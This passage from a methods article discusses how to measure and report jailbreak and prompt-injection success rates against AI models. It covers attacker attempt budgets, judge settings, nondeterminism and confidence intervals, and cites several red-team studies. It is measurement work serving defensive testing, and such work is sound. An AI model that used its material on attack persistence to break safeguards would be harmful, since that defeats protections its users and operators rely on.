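Making many attempts does not make up for a weak attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to inject instructions into one assistant failed, and warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. If the attempts were independent draws, the 95% upper limit on their success rate is about 0.05%, but that limit applies only to attempts like those already made.

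Since attackers differ in persistence, no single k represents them all. A randomly chosen attacker's chance of success is ASR@k averaged over all attackers' budgets. Suppose that each person attacking systems X and Y picks one random request, and that most try it once while the rest try it 1,000 times. System X is then broken more often if fewer than about 4% of attackers try 1,000 times, and system Y if more do. Nobody has published a reliable distribution of real budgets, so a tester should report the whole curve from k = 1 and let readers apply their own assumptions.

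### What a report should state

The main items on Monteuuis and colleagues' reporting checklist are the judge's temperature and the number of agreeing verdicts required, both when searching for a prompt and when scoring it. They treat the random seed and the target model's temperature as secondary because these rarely changed which attack had the higher success rate. That is a weak reason to omit them if the evidence comes from ten prompts, and the success rate itself can change even when the ranking does not. A fuller report would therefore also state the seed and the target model's temperature.

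- The number of successes and attempts for each request, preferably with the outcomes in order. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. Per-request counts let readers apply the unbiased estimator at any k up to n.
- Both n and k, and whether k applies to a request, a scenario, an account or an attacker. The report should also define one attempt and count calls to any helper models. Unaltered requests should get the same budget as the attack.
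- What varied from one attempt to the next, such as the perturbation, the sampled answer, the session or the verdict, so that readers can tell whether the attempts were worth as much as their number suggests. Stating that the temperature was 0 isn't enough. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at that setting, the answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.
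- The stopping rule, and whether later attempts used the results of earlier ones. For an attack that learns, the report should give the number of complete runs.
- The judge's version, settings and threshold for success, with its rates of false alarms and missed harm for each model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add that the judge that produces the final score should, where possible, be separate from any judge that guided the attack.
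- A confidence interval that treats requests, not attempts, as the independent units. When two systems face the same requests, the report should also give an interval for the difference between them.

Calculating that last interval requires the results for individual requests, because the standard error can differ even when the two percentages are the same. In the test by Beyer and colleagues, Gemma was jailbroken on 87 of 100 requests and Llama on 79. If eight requests succeeded only on Gemma and none only on Llama, the standard error of the eight-point difference is 2.7 points. If 18 succeeded only on Gemma and ten only on Llama, the standard error is 5.2 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.
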